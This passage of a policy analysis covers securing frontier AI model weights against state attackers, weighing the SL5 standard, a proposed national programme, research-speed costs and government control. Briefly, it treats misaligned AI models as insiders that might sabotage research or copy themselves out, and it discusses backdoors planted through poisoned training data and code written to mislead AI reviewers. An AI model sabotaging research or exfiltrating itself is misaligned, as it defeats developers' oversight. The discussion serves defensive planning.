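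Nobody making these judgements, including the companies, claims that a frontier developer could withstand an attack by a determined state. Their agreement is some evidence because their interests differ so much, although some of them may have relied on the same few contacts.

### Buildings and operators

Almost none of this evidence concerns the sites where model weights are stored. None of the ten controls that Anthropic listed in August 2026 deals with guards, doors, visitors or the technicians who repair the machines. Physical security was one of 17 entries in its October 2024 plan, and that entry did not mention data centres.

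Anthropic has had a roadmap goal for data-centre security since October 2026, but has published no test of a building.

Google's accounts of its own data centres are the most detailed. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's assurances about their contracts for the data centres they rent.

Those assurances have to cover more sites every year. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is at different stages of development. It has not published which providers it considers weaker, or which models run on their machines.

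## Could a developer withstand a state's best hackers, and who should pay?

No frontier developer claims that it could stop a determined state today. SL5 is meant to protect against OC5 operations, which are the strongest states' top priorities and can have budgets of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the attackers want more than a model's weights. They might steal research software, collect the model's answers to train a copy, or slip poisoned material into the training data. A state that couldn't steal a model might try to sabotage it to keep a rival country from using it.

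The SL5 Standard also treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider, since they might sabotage research or copy themselves out. Version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at them, though it expects many defences against spies to work against models too. The July attack on Hugging Face makes this gap look more urgent than it did when the standard came out in March.

### Getting ready by 2028 or 2029

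The SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare now what takes longest, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, so that they could switch to SL5 quickly by 2028 or 2029. Its standard allows six months for the switch, and the Institute for Security and Technology gives three to six months.

There is reason to think a developer could withstand a state's best hackers. For decades, governments have built shielded rooms, used two-person rules and encrypted the links between sites, so much of the work is adapting known methods to a much larger scale. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers. Their participation suggests that the companies' own specialists take the goal seriously, but not that their employers have budgeted for it.

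A company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still not be at SL5, because it would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's security requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

The schedule may also be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for companies whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. A company that decided to switch only then would spend up to six months guarding its most valuable model with weaker defences.

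### A national sprint

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's original study of model weights, doubts that companies will do enough by themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a successful attack. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, for example, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

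Nevo therefore proposes a national programme over two to three years, which the White House would coordinate.

| Area | Main projects | Proposed leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that developers rely on, rewrite insecure parts, and prove mathematically that programs behave as specified | NSA, CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Hardware | Help chip makers resist tampering and eavesdropping, fund research on secure chips, and map the supply chain | National Science Foundation, DARPA and the Commerce Department |
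| Staff | Develop background checks and access controls, and protect employees who receive threats | CISA, the defence vetting agency DCSA, and CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI |
| Buildings | Study feasibility, run small pilots, then build full-scale SL5 data centres | Defence and energy departments |
| Shared operations | Attack AI systems in quarterly exercises, and gather intelligence on threats to them | NSA, US Cyber Command and CIA |

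Some of these projects would give companies things they can't buy. The government has protections against hardware tampering that it has sometimes refused to share, and Nevo wants agencies to release or license them. The quarterly exercises would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins, as a state would. Commercial testers can't fully imitate a state's attack, so without these exercises a company's claim to have reached SL5 would be hard to check.

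The data centres would be by far the largest project. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but gives no figure for the rest of the programme. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, much as it does the energy department's national laboratories.

It would first build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them from scratch. These could serve as emergency shelters for models whose importance became clear only after training. But moving a model into a shelter does nothing about copies already stolen, and the model would have been exposed during months of training. Doing a feasibility study, pilots and full-scale construction in sequence would probably also take longer than two to three years.

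Nevo tells people who worry about speed that preparation alone wouldn't slow AI research, because the country would develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them all. This is mostly right, although preparation would take security engineers away from other work. But the decision to use the tools would come when models were becoming strategically important, which is also when a company would least want to slow down.

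### Where the plan could fail

Thiergart and colleagues list three main open questions, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without access to government files. Government help could solve much of this problem. Nevo suggests that agencies develop the checks and that lawmakers consider exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

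It is also unclear whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. The SL5 Standard requires developers to screen all outside material that a model might read, including code, images and configuration files. Some of it could target the defences themselves, because companies use AI models to review code and an attacker can write code to mislead those models.

Even very good screening may not be enough. If an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents and screening catches 99 percent of them, 250 remain, which is as many as Anthropic researchers needed for their backdoors. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to fund research on detection, but aren't sure that the necessary breakthroughs will come. More money and stricter rules can't guarantee them. A developer might therefore become very good at preventing theft while staying vulnerable to tampering.

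It remains unclear whether any long-distance connection between sites can withstand an attack by a state. The standard requires paired encryption devices, but the pairing wouldn't help if both devices relied on the same encryption method and someone broke it. The NSA's warning in December 2026 about AI companies' discoveries in cryptography makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

Chips are another obstacle, mainly because of lead times. Current AI chips lack some of the protections that SL5 needs, and a developer that wants better chips in 2028 probably has to be negotiating with chip makers already.

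### The price in research speed

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who rates OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, expects that stronger protection would slow the companies down. According to Gupta, she thinks they would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access.

OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026. The work had to meet requirements that included stronger encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new standard, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An earlier drive to find and fix security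 flaws took up a quarter of the company's product engineers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*.

A company mostly pays these costs once, when it changes over to better security. SL5 would also slow everyday research for as long as it was in place. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its closest competitor, and isolation slows its research by 20 percent. The competitor would catch up in fifteen months. With a 5 percent slowdown, it would take five years. Anthropic's trials of isolated environments could help show which figure is more realistic, but the company hasn't published the results.

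A theft could erase a developer's lead over the thief in a day, but managers have to weigh that possible loss against the certain slowdown SL5 would cause. They may also worry more about a domestic competitor than a foreign intelligence service, while a government is likely to worry more about the latter. SL5 could therefore be worthwhile for the country even if it isn't for the company, which is the best argument for spending public money on it.

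If a rule required every American developer to isolate its research, none would lose ground to the others by complying. They could still lose ground to foreign developers that didn't isolate their research, but if those developers depend heavily on copying American models, better security would slow them down too.

### Would a stolen model soon be worthless?

Some of the value of SL5 disappears if anyone can soon download a model nearly as good as the stolen one. OpenAI has said that recent open-weight models, whose weights are public, are only a few months behind the frontier in hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Spending tens of billions of dollars to protect a few months' lead sounds excessive.

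The lead may be longer than that. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, predicted in the summer of 2026 that China would have a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year or early 2027. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview running in April 2026, so his forecast implies a gap of at least eight months. Remler's forecast was about one model and OpenAI's estimate was about one type of ability, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

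Comparisons of published models also leave out the time a developer uses a model privately. If a company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an equally good open model came out three months after the release, a spy who copied the company's model at the start of internal use would have had it seven months before the open model was available.

Those months could matter a great deal. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, argues that each month of delay for China gives the United States another month to build safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A stolen model that could do AI research might also help the thief build the next one, so a lead of seven months could grow. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to get a growing share of a frontier model's value from using it for their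 own research. Companies might never release some of these models.

The objection is much stronger for older models, which supports limiting SL5 to the most capable models and the research behind them, as the standard does. But a company then has to keep deciding which models still need SL5, and it will be under commercial pressure to remove that protection too early.

### Promises, legal duties and state help

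American policy relies on companies to volunteer, both in the White House accord of September 2026 and in the partnerships promised in NSPM-11. Whitesides and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have introduced a bill that would continue this approach by having NIST develop voluntary standards. The bill's provisions on protecting models concern distillation, so they would do little to stop someone from stealing weights.

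Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up and easy to change. But they also let the least careful company do nothing, which gives its competitors less reason to accept a slowdown. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

OpenAI also supports legal duties, at least in general terms. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from 21 October 2026, the company asks governments to require developers, services that host and run models, organisations that offer models to customers, and users all to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to help modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions. Separately, OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with stronger cybersecurity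 protections and clear requirements for reporting incidents.

Dividing responsibility by control makes sense when a developer rents its machines, because the company that runs the data centre would have its own legal duty to protect it. But each company could assume that the other was supervising a technician who worked for one and repaired the other's servers. A duty to "secure" a system also has to specify which attackers the system must withstand. Stopping amateurs may be enough for a small business that uses a chatbot, but that standard would be far too low for a developer's best model.

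*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 policy proposal, would have the government set the required levels of protection. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to create a hazard scale for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, with required safeguards at each level. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. Companies could no longer decide for themselves how much protection is enough, but six months is very little time to settle questions on which security experts still disagree.

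In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that Congress could make companies fix their vulnerability to weight theft before they train more powerful models. He speculates that China may already be stealing weights, but the rule could make sense even if that is wrong. Its effect would depend almost entirely on what counted as fixed. Requiring SL3 might mean a fairly short delay for OpenAI and Anthropic, while requiring SL5 might stop them from training stronger models until 2028 or later.

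President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto a law that imposed them. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Wiblin's count, Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so even if they all agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks rules against the theft of model weights could attract that much support, and that Congress could attach some measures to bills the president can't easily reject, such as the annual defence bill.

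Rosen and Nevo focus more on what the state should supply. Rosen wants companies to get classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise, and Nevo adds staff vetting and buildings. Legal duties are compatible with state help, and a strict duty might be unfair without it, because no company can legally search intelligence files to check its staff. The harder dispute is over who should pay. Developers profit from the models and could be expected to pay for good commercial security. The case for public money is stronger when the protection mainly benefits the country, as with defences against wartime backdoors.

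A government could also ask for something in return. Leading developers want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it to companies that agree to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The public would then get open models as well as a promise of better security. Regular releases would also make older models less worth stealing, but the companies would give away products they might otherwise sell.

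### Protection and control

A developer that depends on the state for intelligence, vetting and buildings would find it harder to refuse the state's other demands. The government already forced an Anthropic model off the market in June 2026. Emil Michael, vice chair of the president's AI task force, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

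The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government doesn't have to publish its reasons or meet fixed criteria, and that companies can't appeal. It worries that a president could punish a company for political reasons, for instance because its model seemed "too woke", and call this a safety measure. Government-owned data centres would give the government even more power over companies. If a company could run its best model only in a defence department building, officials could put pressure on it just by limiting access.

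Congress could reduce this danger by specifying in law what agencies may demand, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal. Nevo's plan also allows companies to use the new security tools in their own buildings. Companies that did so would keep more independence, but they would have to pay for construction and might still rely on the government for vetting.

Outsiders would also see less of what happens inside. Nevo's proposal would admit only vetted people needed to run the site, which would normally exclude journalists and most academic researchers. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. SL5 would further limit what outsiders can see of the models that companies are least likely to release.

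One answer is to put independent examiners inside the companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for giving evaluators access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Each examiner is another person a spy could recruit, but most could test a model through an interface without access to its weights. Wiblin wants Congress to question company staff under oath, which would need no new law. Lawmakers could hear the most sensitive answers in private, but the public would then have to trust those lawmakers to object if something was wrong.
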